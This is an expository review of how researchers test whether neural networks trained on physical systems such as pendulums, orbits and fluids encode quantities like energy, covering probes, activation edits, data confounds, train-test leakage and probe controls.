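# Decodable and causally used physical variables inside neural networks

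## What has to be shown: that a quantity can be read out, and that the network uses it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. Scientists train such networks on simulations or measurements of physical systems, such as pendulums, fluids and the weather, and use them in place of slower conventional simulations. Usually nobody writes the laws of motion into the network, so researchers want to find out whether a trained network's internal numbers encode quantities such as energy or momentum.

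A network that predicts a pendulum's motion may encode the pendulum's energy in a form that a small added model can read out, yet compute its predictions without using that energy. Most of the difficulty in this field comes from this gap between what can be read out and what the network uses.

### A network that predicts a pendulum

Take a weight on a light rod, swinging without friction. Two numbers describe it at any moment: the angle θ from the vertical, and the angular velocity ω, which is the rate at which the angle changes. In units where mass, rod length and gravity all equal one, the pendulum obeys

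dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = −sin θ.

Over a short time step Δt, the angle therefore changes by about ω·Δt and the velocity by about −sin θ·Δt. A predictor network takes in θ and ω and outputs either their values one step later or, as in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski, 2019), their rates of change, which a numerical integrator adds up into a trajectory. Repeatedly feeding the new values of θ and ω back in produces a rollout. Some networks take video as input instead of numbers. Greydanus and colleagues gave theirs two successive frames at a time, because a single frame shows the pendulum's position but not its velocity.

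Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026), in *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, trained a typical small predictor with two inputs, three layers of 64 units and two outputs, for a total of 8,642 weights and offsets. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it, adds an offset, and squashes the result into the range from −1 to 1. The 64 numbers that one layer produces for a given input are the hidden state at that layer, and each number is an activation. No single activation has to equal the angle or the velocity, because the information is usually spread across many of them.

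### Probes and edits

To find out whether a layer carries ω, a researcher freezes the network, runs a large set of pendulum states through it, and records the layer's hidden state h and the true ω for each. Ordinary regression finds the weights w and offset b that bring w·h + b as close as possible to ω. This added model is a linear probe. A nonlinear probe may also multiply or square activations, and is often a small network itself.

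The usual score is R², computed on states that played no part in the fit:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared probe errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean).

If the true values have a variance of 0.04 and the probe's mean squared error is 0.004, R² is 0.9. A probe that always guesses the mean scores 0. The score depends on the spread of the data as well as on the probe, since a quantity that never varies has no variance to explain.

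A probe only observes. An edit changes the hidden state partway through a run, and the remaining layers then finish the calculation from the changed numbers. In an interchange the replacement value comes from a run on another input, the donor. Suppose u is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, and the hidden state measures 0.3 along u while the donor's measures 0.8. The edit adds 0.5·u and leaves everything at right angles to u as it was. In symbols, with s for the original input and s′ for the donor,

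h_edited = h(s) + u·(u·h(s′) − u·h(s)).

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for taking networks apart, explains in general terms that if an interchange shifts the output towards the donor's property, the network uses what the researcher transplanted. Steering is cruder because the researcher chooses how much of a fixed direction to add, with no donor to set the amount.

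### Which quantities a prediction needs

Physical quantities differ in whether a next-step predictor has any call for them, and it pays to settle this before fitting a single probe.

| Kind of quantity | Pendulum example | Does next-step prediction need it? |
|---|---|---|
| State variable | Angle, angular velocity | Yes, in some set of coordinates |
| Derived quantity | Kinetic energy ½ω²; gravity's pull −sin θ | Only if the update rule contains it, as it does −sin θ |
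| Conserved quantity | Total energy | No, if the full state is available |
| Fixed parameter | Rod length, mass | Length, if it differs between pendulums; mass, never |

Total energy, E = ½ω² + (1 − cos θ), is itself a derived quantity, and it stays constant because the two equations of motion make its rate of change ω·(−sin θ) + sin θ·ω, which is zero. A pendulum passing through the bottom (θ = 0, ω = 1) and one at rest for an instant at 60 degrees (ω = 0) both have energy 0.5. A hundredth of a time unit later, the first has moved by 0.01 and kept its speed, while the second has hardly moved and has begun to fall back. Angle and velocity together are therefore enough to predict how each pendulum will move, but energy alone is not.

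This is why reading energy out of a pendulum network is weak evidence that the network uses energy. To predict the motion, the hidden state must carry θ and ω, or something equivalent. Energy is a function of those two numbers, so a flexible enough probe may compute it from them even if the network never does. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, call next-state prediction from the full state the worst case for finding that a network uses a conserved quantity.

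Such a network could still use energy. It could store the angle, the energy and the direction of swing, and recover the velocity as ±√(2(E − 1 + cos θ)). Training does not prevent this, so only examining the network's internals can rule it out. Some tasks require energy or a stand-in for it. For example, a network that must output the highest angle the pendulum will reach has to compute arccos(1 − E), which is 60 degrees for both pendulums above.

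Over long rollouts, energy also serves as a check on the result. The plain network of Kemunto and colleagues was very accurate over a third of a swing, but after about 16 swings its average energy error had grown 33-fold and was 42 times higher than that of a rival network built around an energy function. This drift shows that a network can predict the next step well without any mechanism that keeps energy constant. It does not show whether energy can be read from the network's hidden state, which could contain a good running estimate of energy even as the network's predictions slowly fail to conserve it.

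The rival design, which Greydanus and colleagues introduced, outputs one energy-like number H and derives the motion from the slopes of H. The prediction is computed from an energy function by construction, but it depends only on that function's slopes, so adding the same constant to H at every state does not change the predicted motion. "The network uses energy" can mean several things, and an experimenter has to say which one they are testing.

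A network can predict a pendulum's motion without representing the pendulum's fixed parameters in its hidden state. Mass cancels out of the equation of motion. If every training pendulum has the same rod length, that length ends up in the weights, and no probe can find it in the hidden state because it never varies. If length differs between pendulums and the input omits it, the network has to work out its effect from earlier observations, but it still need not compute the parameter itself. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) gives an example. For small swings, the acceleration is proportional to the angle, a₁ = kθ₁, where k depends on the length. To predict the acceleration at a new angle θ₂, a network can compute k = a₁/θ₁ and multiply it by θ₂, or it can compute θ₂/θ₁ and multiply that by a₁, without ever computing k.

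### Decodable and causally used

A quantity is decodable at a layer if a probe recovers it from the hidden state, with R² near 1, on data not used to fit the probe. It is causally used if changing it inside the network changes the prediction in the way physics requires. The prediction has to change in that specific way because almost any large enough edit to the hidden state will alter the output somehow. For example, if an edit raises ω from 1.0 to 1.5 at the bottom of the swing, the predicted angle after 0.01 time units should go from 0.010 to 0.015, and a change of a different size or sign would not show causal use.

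Whether a quantity is decodable depends on the kind of probe. Liao and Cao gave a pendulum network a two-unit layer and found that a linear probe recovered almost none of the energy there (R² about 0.003). The layer held the pendulum's angle θ and angular velocity ω instead. The states (θ, ω) and (−θ, −ω) have the same energy, but any weighted sum of θ and ω flips sign between them, so the best linear fit is flat. A probe that could square its inputs would not have this limitation.

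With both definitions in hand, all four combinations turn up in the pendulum.

In an ordinary next-step predictor, angular velocity should be both decodable and used, meaning that a probe can read it and editing it changes the next angle by the right amount. Energy in the same network can be decodable but unused, as Liao and Cao measured. Mass is neither decodable nor used, because the inputs contain no trace of it and the motion does not depend on it.

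In the remaining case, the network uses a quantity that a linear probe cannot detect. The pendulum's motion is symmetric, so a network might store the angle θ together with the speed v at which the weight moves away from the vertical, counted as negative when it falls back. The angular velocity ω then equals v on the right-hand side and −v on the left, so any fixed weight on v that fits one side has the wrong sign on the other. The angle does not help either, because the pendulum passes through each angle equally often in both directions. Over complete swings, a linear probe for ω therefore scores an R² of zero. Yet θ and v together determine ω, and changing v changes the network's predicted next angle just as changing the pendulum's velocity would. A researcher who relied on the linear probe would wrongly report that this network predicts motion without using velocity.

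### How probing acquired its second half

That last case has a real counterpart in work on board games, which came some years after probing began. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted linear probes to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. They kept the probes from influencing the network and meant them to test whether information about some factor is present at a given place. Their own data gave reason for caution, because even in an untrained network, a probe on the randomly weighted early layers cut the error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%.

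Language researchers then used the method to look for grammar inside their models, and Belinkov (2021) reviewed its limitations in *Probing Classifiers*. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any answer. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences about as well as they did from networks trained on mixed tenses (82.2% against 82.4% for the simplest design, where guessing gives 50%). Much of the tense information came from pretrained word representations. In a further test on artificial strings, the networks even encoded the presence of a letter that the experimenters had inserted at random. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* concludes that probe accuracy cannot show what a network relies on. It also suggests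 that a negative result may be more informative than a positive one, but the board-game results cast doubt on this.

In the same year *Amnesic Probing* (2020) added an intervention, which removes a property from the hidden state and measures how the network's behaviour changes. High probe accuracy again turned out to be a poor guide to whether the network uses the property. Removal shows only whether the network gets worse. Replacing one value with another allows a sharper test, because the experimenter can say beforehand what the new output should be.

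Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, ran that test on Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the discs they trap. They trained a network only on lists of moves, and it learned to continue them legally. Linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer, hardly better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes misclassified as few as 1.7%. The team then altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, ran the rest of the network, and compared its top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board. There were 0.12 errors per position on average, against 2.68 without the edit. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach.

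The linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the squares as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Black and white swap these roles every turn, much as ω and v swap signs on the two sides of the pendulum. With the new labels, linear probes on the same network reached 99.6% accuracy, and adding a single vector to each layer edited the board as effectively as the more elaborate procedure had (0.10 errors). A negative probe result is therefore informative only if the probe could have expressed the encoding the network has.

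Nanda and colleagues also found that late in the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its moves in these cases. It seems that a network can use a quantity even when it has other ways to reach the answer.

The distinction between information that a network merely represents and information that its later computation uses is now standard. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) states it as a principle and also finds support for it in neuroscience. Work on physics has adopted it too. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) treats a successful probe on a video generator as evidence of correlation, and tests with steering whether the generator uses the information.

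### Why physics makes a good test bed

Ravichander and colleagues pointed out that for most language tasks nobody can list exactly which skills the task requires, so a claim that a network "needs" tense can't be checked against a known answer. For a simulated pendulum, the equations show which quantities the next step depends on, and a simulator supplies the true value of each. In the reference trajectories of Kemunto and colleagues, energy, which should stay constant, varied by less than one part in a billion over 16 swings.

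The correct effect of an edit is also easy to compute. If an edit changes the angular velocity ω to 1.5, the experimenter can restart the simulator from that state to see what should happen. The rules of Othello likewise determine the legal moves on an edited board, but a square can only change from one label to another. Physical quantities vary continuously, so the experimenter can also test the size of the effect, for example by checking that twice the change in velocity moves the next angle twice as far.

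Some edits to physical variables also have no correct outcome to compare the network's output with, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with board squares. For example, a pendulum's energy can't rise while its angle and speed stay fixed, so an edit that raises only the energy describes an impossible pendulum.

The reference values computed from the equations are also only as accurate as the match between the equations and the data. Greydanus and colleagues trained one of their energy-based networks on readings from a real pendulum with slight friction. The real pendulum lost energy, while the energy of the network's simulated pendulum stayed roughly constant.

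## Collecting data in which physical quantities vary separately

A simulator supplies the true value of every quantity, but two quantities may still rise and fall together across the simulated examples. A probe for one then also predicts the other, so researchers cannot tell from its score which of the two the hidden state carries. A better probe does not remove this confounding, because the ambiguity is in the data, so they have to address it when choosing what to simulate or record.

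### Orbits that one number describes

A planet of unit mass on a circular orbit of radius r around a star has speed v = 1/√r, energy E = −1/(2r) and angular momentum L = √r (here, speed times distance from the star). These formulas use units where GM, the gravitational constant times the star's mass, equals 1. Increasing r from 1 to 4 changes v from 1 to 0.5, E from −0.5 to −0.125 and L from 1 to 2.

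Suppose a network's hidden state encodes only angular momentum L. On circular orbits, the energy is E = −1/(2L²), so a nonlinear probe can recover it perfectly. If the radii are spread evenly between 1 and 4, the best linear fit from L to E also has an R² of 0.93. A researcher who saw only that score would conclude that the network encodes energy.

Energy and angular momentum can vary separately in elliptical orbits. An ellipse has a size a (half its longest diameter) and an eccentricity e, which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 as the orbit gets longer and thinner. The orbit's energy is E = −1/(2a) and its angular momentum is L = √(a(1 − e²)). An orbit with a = 1 and e = 0.6 has E = −0.5, the same as the circle of radius 1, but L = 0.8 instead of 1. An orbit with a = 4 and e ≈ 0.866 has L = 1, like that circle, but E = −0.125. Speed can also vary while energy stays the same. On the first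 ellipse, the planet moves at 2 when it is closest to the star and at 0.5 when it is farthest away.

Sampling a and e independently still leaves E and L correlated, because both depend on a. With a spread evenly from 1 to 4 and e from 0 to 0.8, a straight line from L predicts E with an R² of 0.61. To remove the remaining correlation, the researcher has to draw E and L themselves independently. L cannot exceed √a, which limits the available combinations. Every combination of a between 1 and 4 with L between 0.5 and 1 is possible, but the large orbits among them are all very elongated. At a = 4 and L = 0.5, the planet passes within 0.13 of the star, where a simulator needs very small time steps. The dataset also contains no large, round orbits, the kind most planets in our solar system follow.

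Work on language models shows most clearly how much correlations in the fitting data matter in practice. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, fitted 70 probes to each of two models to distinguish biographies of surgeons from biographies of nurses, using texts in which gender went along with occupation 90% of the time. In one model, 65 of the 70 probes were as accurate as the best. When only the gender in a biography changed, however, the scores of these 65 moved by 9% to 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses. These differences did not affect accuracy, because a score that depends mostly on occupation and slightly on gender still ranks every surgeon above every nurse. Fitting the probes on texts in which gender and occupation were independent removed most of the effect. In restaurant reviews, however, some probes for the writer's opinion of the service still responded to the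 opinion of the food after this kind of fitting, apparently because the model encodes the two opinions along similar directions.

If quantities are correlated in the network's own training data, the network may never learn to tell them apart. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) studied this with images of simple objects whose size and viewing angle varied together. Networks that also received paired images as weak supervision often separated the two factors perfectly despite the correlation. When a quantity never varies, as in fine-tuning data where every star has the same mass, the data contain no variation from which to learn it separately.

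### Matched sets and held-out combinations

A researcher can also hold one quantity fixed, rather than making the two independent, and see whether the other is still readable. *Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks* (Wetzel, Melko and colleagues, 2020) did this with the same orbits, again with GM = 1. Its network received a planet's position and velocity at two moments, reduced each observation to a single number, and used the two numbers to classify whether the observations came from the same trajectory. It was right about 97% of the time on new pairs. The number was the angular momentum L, up to scale and a constant, and it showed no correlation with energy. Either quantity would have worked, since both stay constant along an orbit. The network may have learned L because L is a simple combination of products of the inputs, x·v_y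 − y·v_x, while energy also requires 1/r.

Wetzel and colleagues then simulated orbits that all had the same angular momentum and trained the network again. It reached about 99% accuracy, and its single number now followed the energy. A matched set can't show the role of the quantity it fixes. Fixing a quantity can also leave the network nothing to find. When the team ran a similar test on events in special relativity and fixed the one quantity on which all observers agree, the network reached only 57%, where guessing gives 50%.

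Testing a probe on held-out combinations of quantities requires less control over the simulator. A researcher can fit an energy probe on nearly circular orbits and test it on the elongated orbit with a = 4 and L = 1. If the probe actually reads angular momentum, it will predict E = −0.5, the energy of a circular orbit with L = 1, although the true energy is −0.125. Klein used a related check on the texts where occupation and gender disagreed. Choosing probes by their accuracy on these texts reduced the influence of gender and lowered the ordinary accuracy score, which has a maximum of 1, by at most 0.012 on average. Klein calls this only a stress test, because a probe that had learned gender backwards would also pass. Failure is ambiguous too, because the probe may have learned the wrong quantity, or the network may encode the right one differently in unfamiliar conditions.

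When a dataset is a grid of physical values, the test set can contain new examples without containing any new combinations of values. For *LeHami* (2026), a study of networks that predict pendulum video, the researchers generated swings for set values of rod length, and in one dataset also of mass. They represented every cell of the grid equally in the training, validation and test data, so the test measures performance on new swings of familiar pendulums. Testing a new combination of length and mass would require keeping a whole cell out of training.

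### When the data already exist

Researchers can't change a planet's orbit, and much scientific data contains correlations that they can't remove by experiment. One option is to give some examples more weight than others. *Robust Anomaly Detection for Particle Physics Using Multi-Background Representation Learning* (Gandrakota, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The researchers wanted a network to recognise which process had produced a jet without relying on the jet's mass, which differs between processes. They gave each jet the weight p(y)/p(y|z), where y is the process and z the mass. If half of all jets come from process A but 80% of the heavy ones do, a heavy jet from A has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a heavy jet from any other process has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. In the weighted data, mass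 no longer predicts the process.

The same weights can be used to fit a probe, but they make the result depend on the rare examples and cannot make up for missing ones. For example, no weighting of circular orbits will produce an orbit with the energy of a circular orbit at r = 1 and the angular momentum of one at r = 4.

Partial correlation corrects for a third quantity by arithmetic. If x and y correlate at r_xy, and each correlates with z at r_xz and r_yz, the correlation that remains after removing the linear effect of z is

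r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

In the simulated collisions of *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, momentum and kinetic energy have a correlation of 0.85, and their correlations with total mass are 0.71 and 0.73, respectively. Controlling for mass leaves a partial correlation of (0.85 − 0.518)/0.481 ≈ 0.69. Mass accounts for only part of the correlation, and the rest presumably comes from speed, which raises both quantities. A probe that predicts momentum well on these videos could still be relying on kinetic energy. Mass also depends on ball size in these scenes, and the probes for momentum and radius were among those that transferred worst to scenes with a different appearance.

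The partial correlation formula removes only linear relationships. For circular orbits with radii between 1 and 4, the partial correlation of E and L given r is 0.98, even though fixing r fixes both E and L. The correlation remains because E and L curve in similar ways as functions of r. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes an alternative, conditional probing, which compares a probe on the hidden state alone with one that also receives the control variable. The paper also proposes its own method, which reverses the usual direction by predicting the hidden state from known features. This method also controls for correlated features, but it still only observes the network without intervening on it.

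### Why conserved quantities are especially exposed

A probe for a conserved quantity can accidentally learn to recognise trajectories, the task that Wetzel and colleagues set their network. A conserved quantity has a single value per trajectory, so anything else that stays constant along a trajectory and differs between trajectories will predict it, such as the background of a video, the length of the rod or some trace of the starting position.

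A dataset of 20 pendulum swings, each recorded for 100 frames, has 2,000 frames but only 20 energies, one per swing. A linear probe on 64 activations has 65 parameters, enough to assign the right energy to each swing if the hidden state consistently identifies the swing. If the researcher shuffles the frames and tests on a random fifth of them, the training set will almost certainly include frames from every test swing. The probe can then score an R² near 1 even if the hidden state doesn't encode energy. Holding out whole swings for testing prevents this.

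Researchers in other fields have measured how much a careless split between training and test data can exaggerate a model's accuracy. *Protocol before progress* (2026) tested this on networks that forecast ship positions. When the training and test data contained different ships, the error after an hour was 0.63 to 0.68 of the error from assuming constant velocity, regardless of network size. When the data were split by random time windows, so that the same ship could appear in both sets, the ratio fell from 0.610 to 0.219 as the network grew. Larger networks gained because they had more room to learn individual ships, and a large nonlinear probe could gain in the same way.

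Splitting by time is not enough either. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compares three ways of dividing film-like scenes for a network that separates surface colour from lighting. The quality score for surface colour was 17.65 decibels with random frames, 17.28 when the network trained on the earlier part of each scene and was tested on the later part, and 16.16 on scenes it had never seen. Stricter splits give less precise results because they leave fewer independent test cases, and scores for lighting varied most between runs on the unseen scenes. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* still kept whole videos out of each fit when probing video generators. A position probe in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) used a random split of 20,000 rows, and its description states that it does not measure generalisation to new episodes.

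Even with a correct split, finding energy in a network's hidden states does not show that training put it there. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, searched the hidden states of a network trained on pendulum video for combinations that stay constant along each trajectory. Six untrained copies of the network also contained such combinations, whose correlations with energy ranged from 0.17 to 0.91. For a frictionless pendulum, energy is essentially the only quantity that stays constant within a swing and differs between swings, so the search will find it in any hidden state that retains angle and velocity. Bao therefore also trained matched models on a damped pendulum, which has no such quantity.

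Time confounds probing in systems that lose energy. As a stirred fluid settles, its energy, fine structure and number of eddies all fall, so a hidden state that encodes only a frame's time will seem to encode all three. In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) fitted each quantity's average course over time on the training data, separately for each type of starting condition, and scored probes only on how well they predicted departures from it. This correction is conservative, because a network that encodes the decay for good physical reasons gets no credit for doing so.

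### A fluid model and its control on false physics

Modgil applied several of these precautions together in the first of three pre-registered studies, which tested whether a network trained to predict fluid flow organises its hidden state around fluid quantities. The data were 2,000 two-dimensional flows, simulated on a 64-by-64 grid using the Navier–Stokes equations (the standard equations of fluid motion) with no stirring after the start. Viscosity varied from flow to flow and was zero in a quarter of them. Modgil split the flows by trajectory, held out 276, and tested on them once, after publishing the decision rules.

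The main model was a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It takes two successive frames and predicts how a slowly updated copy of its own encoder will describe a later frame, so it never has to draw the future flow. Probes read the average of its feature map, 128 numbers per frame. Modgil compared it with three controls that share its encoder:

- an untrained network, which shows what random weights already expose;
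- a static model, which learns to describe shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of one frame alike and never sees time;
- a second JEPA trained on false physics. It started from the same initial flows, but in its data each wave component of the flow simply faded and shifted at random rates. Real eddies push one another around, and these did not. The false dynamics conserve neither energy nor enstrophy.

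Enstrophy is the total squared spin of the fluid, and palinstrophy measures how sharply the spin changes from place to place. The Okubo–Weiss fraction is the share of the area where rotation outweighs stretching.

There were three criteria. For *structure*, the JEPA had to beat the untrained network on at least three of five quantities, including the Okubo–Weiss fraction, either by 0.20 in R² or by halving the unexplained variance. Modgil required the Okubo–Weiss fraction so that a network could not pass using only quantities that mostly reflect how strong the flow is. For the *hidden parameter*, viscosity, the probe needed an R² of at least 0.6 and at least 0.3 above the untrained network's. For *prominence*, Modgil used the frictionless flows, where enstrophy is conserved, and found the three directions in the hidden state that vary least within trajectories relative to between them. The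 best of the three had to correlate with enstrophy at 0.8 or more, and the untrained network's best correlation had to be below 0.8 and at least 0.1 lower than the JEPA's.

| Quantity | Untrained | JEPA | JEPA on false physics | Static model | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enstrophy | 0.727 | 0.930 | 0.956 | 0.973 | 0.864 |
| Palinstrophy | 0.437 | 0.746 | 0.802 | 0.900 | 0.637 |
| Vortex count | 0.531 | 0.752 | 0.789 | 0.842 | 0.731 |
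| Okubo–Weiss fraction | 0.456 | 0.507 | 0.504 | 0.673 | 0.656 |
| Dissipation | 0.134 | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.191 | 0.334 |
| Viscosity, from two frames | 0.481 | 0.457 | 0.522 | 0.699 | 0.781 |
| Prominence of enstrophy (correlation) | 0.514 | 0.356 | 0.470 | 0.486 | 0.800 |

All rows but the last are R² values, averaged over three training runs, and most quantities are on a logarithmic scale. The JEPA passed on three structure quantities but not on the Okubo–Weiss fraction, and it did no better than random weights on viscosity or prominence. The verdict was "not supported". The pass on vortex count also looked doubtful. Trained networks depend less than untrained ones on where an eddy falls on the grid, and when Modgil averaged the readings over small shifts of the input, the gain on vortex count shrank from 0.221 to 0.176, below the passing threshold.

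R² for enstrophy rose from 0.727 in the untrained network to 0.930 in the JEPA trained on real physics. The control was a second JEPA trained on false physics, with the same architecture, training objective and starting flows but a different law of motion. Any gain that both models made must come from something they share, such as learning to summarise smooth, slowly changing images. Only an advantage over the control could count as an effect of Navier–Stokes dynamics, and the real-physics model had none. The control was significantly better on enstrophy, palinstrophy and vortex count.

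The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the false flows change less from frame to frame, which makes them easier to predict, and the static model benefits from shifted and mirrored images that the JEPA never sees. All the results also come from one small network design. Without the mandatory Okubo–Weiss clause, the JEPA would have earned "partially supported", but the model trained on false physics would have passed the same structure test, so the clause did not decide the matter by itself.

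The prominence test could not have worked for energy, because the untrained network's best slow direction already had a correlation of 0.948 with it. The network's input is the velocity field, and energy is half the mean square of that field. Only a fourth model, trained to draw the future velocity field, met the prominence rule for enstrophy, with a correlation of 0.821, which Modgil had not predicted. Modgil then tested this model on 300 new flows that all started with the same energy, so that a direction could not appear to track enstrophy just by tracking energy. The correlation on these flows rose to 0.979, compared with 0.177 for the untrained network.

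### Mass, charge and the choice of experiment

In the fluid study, the data for every model came from flows that evolved without intervention. An experimenter can also act on the same object in different ways, and the choice of actions determines which physical quantities can be separated. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues, 2026) works this out for an object with mass m and charge q.

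The network has two encoders. One turns observations of the object into a few numbers. The other takes only the name of the experiment and sets how much noise to add to each number. A decoder then predicts the outcome from the noisy numbers. Training increases the noise wherever this doesn't worsen the prediction, so a number stays clean only in experiments where it helps predict the outcome.

One experiment was a collision with a heavier object of mass M moving at speed v_H, which sends the object off at a steady speed of 2M·v_H/(M + m). The other was an electric field of strength E, in which the object covers a distance (qE/m)t² in time t, in the paper's convention. The network stored m for the collision, as the team expected, but for the field it stored q/m instead of m and q separately. An object with mass 1 and charge 1 moves in the field exactly like one with mass 2 and charge 2, so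 predicting the motion doesn't require q by itself. A probe could still recover q by multiplying m and q/m, but the probe would then be computing the charge, not the network.

An object's weight, mg, does not depend on its charge, and the electric force on it when held at rest, qE, does not depend on its mass. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues prove that if a network has to predict the weight alone, the electric force alone, and both together, then every minimal set of internal numbers that suffices for these tasks keeps mass and charge separate. Without the experiment that measures only the electric force, the guarantee no longer holds for charge. The pair (m, m + q) then works as well as (m, q), because the network uses the second number only alongside the first. The theorem separates the quantities that several experiments have in common, up to a change of scale such as m² for m.

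The proof assumes that each outcome depends only on the object and the chosen experiment. To see what happens when this assumption fails, the team added a magnetic field that acted during both experiments and bent the object's path by an amount that depends on q/m. The network still kept mass separate when the field was weak. As the field grew, predicting the collision also required the charge, both internal numbers became active in both experiments, and each became a mixture of mass and charge.

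## Fitting a probe that reads a quantity instead of computing it

Varying every quantity independently in the data removes one source of false positives, but the probe itself is another. It may do a calculation that the network never does, such as multiplying m by q/m to get the charge. The risk is greatest for quantities that can be computed from the state variables with a short formula, and energy is the standard example.

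### Energy from a layer that holds only position and velocity

A mass on a spring has energy E = (x² + v²)/2, where x is its position and v its velocity, in units where the mass and the spring's stiffness both equal 1. Suppose a layer holds only x and v, and no part of the network squares them. Let x and v vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and let ⟨ ⟩ denote an average over the data.

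A linear probe predicts w₁x + w₂v + b. The best w₁ is the covariance of x with E divided by the variance of x, and

cov(x, E) = ½(⟨x³⟩ − ⟨x⟩⟨x²⟩) = 0,

because ⟨x⟩ and ⟨x³⟩ both vanish on a symmetric range. The same holds for v. The best linear probe therefore outputs the mean energy, 1/3, for every state, and its R² is 0. A quadratic probe, which may also use x², v² and xv, puts a weight of ½ on x² and on v² and reaches an R² of 1. It would score 1 on any layer that keeps x and v, including one that just copies the input.

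Now let both variables run only from 0 to 1, as if the recordings caught only the part of each oscillation in which the mass moves outward on one side. The averages of x, x², x³ and x⁴ become 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, so

cov(x, x²) = 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12 and var(x) = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

The best straight line through x² has a slope of 1, and the best linear probe for energy is (x + v)/2 − 1/6. Its output has a variance of ¼(1/12 + 1/12) = 1/24. The variance of x² is 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, so the variance of E is ¼(4/45 + 4/45) = 2/45. Dividing the two gives

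R² = (1/24)/(2/45) = 45/48 ≈ 0.94.

The layer still holds only x and v. The linear probe does well because x² is nearly a straight line between 0 and 1.

### Why a linear probe is no guarantee

Researchers often prefer linear probes because a weighted sum can't square its inputs. But a wide layer, even an untrained one, may already contain enough nonlinear functions of the network's input for a linear probe to compute a squared quantity from them.

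With x and v again ranging from −1 to 1, a linear probe can read four units that output max(0, x), max(0, −x), max(0, v) and max(0, −v). Units like these, which replace negative values with zero, are common in neural networks. The first two outputs add up to |x|, which is uniform between 0 and 1 when x is uniform between −1 and 1. Since x² = |x|², the calculation above applies unchanged. A linear probe on these four units scores 0.94, while a linear probe on x and v scored 0. Units with other offsets would add more bends to the probe's weighted sum and bring it closer to the parabola.

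Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, prove more generally that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth function of the input, given enough random nonlinear features. To measure how wide a layer has to be, they drew two numbers between −1 and 1, passed them through 256 fixed random cosines, and fed the result to an untrained network. A linear probe recovered the two numbers with an R² close to 1 once the layer had about 100 units.

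The effect is weaker in a real image model. Kutluozen and colleagues tested a version of DINOv3, a model trained on unlabelled images, that summarises each picture in 768 numbers. On drawn scenes, linear probes recovered the positions of people and animals with an average R² of 0.88, against 0.33 for an untrained copy. Much of that gap came from the probes' ridge regression penalty, which discourages large weights. The penalty was the same for both networks, but it hurt the untrained one more because its features vary less. When the team tuned the penalty, the untrained score rose to 0.66.

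Kutluozen and colleagues predicted the quantity from the hidden state, then predicted the hidden state from the quantity and measured how much of its variance this explained. A high score in both directions is harder to get by accident. In the simulation, the trained network scored 0.99 on the reverse test if training penalised large weights and 0.78 if it did not, and the random network scored about 0.2. All three had a forward R² of about 1. DINOv3 had a reverse score of 0.18, and its untrained copy 0.02. A low reverse score means that the quantity accounts for little of the layer's variation, but the network may still depend on it.

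### Six controls, tried on the copying layer

Each of the usual controls rules out a different explanation for a high score. The table shows the result each would give for the quadratic energy probe on the layer that holds only x and v, both between −1 and 1.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | Result for the quadratic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Same probe on the raw inputs | The probe does the calculation | R² = 1 on the inputs too, which exposes the probe |
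| Untrained baseline | Architecture and random weights are enough | Close to 1 if the random layer preserves x and v, which exposes it |
| Shuffled labels | The probe memorises examples | 0 with shuffled labels, so the probe passes |
| Sweep over probe size | A bigger probe would do no better | 0 for linear, 1 for quadratic and above, a warning sign |
| Description length | The probe needs a long rule or many examples | Short, so the probe passes |
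| Unseen physical regime | The score depends on the range of the data | 1 everywhere, so the probe passes |

Three of the six controls were not designed to detect a probe that computes a quantity instead of reading it, and they fail to do so. A probe that has learned the correct formula for energy passes them because it has not memorised anything, needs few examples and works in every regime.

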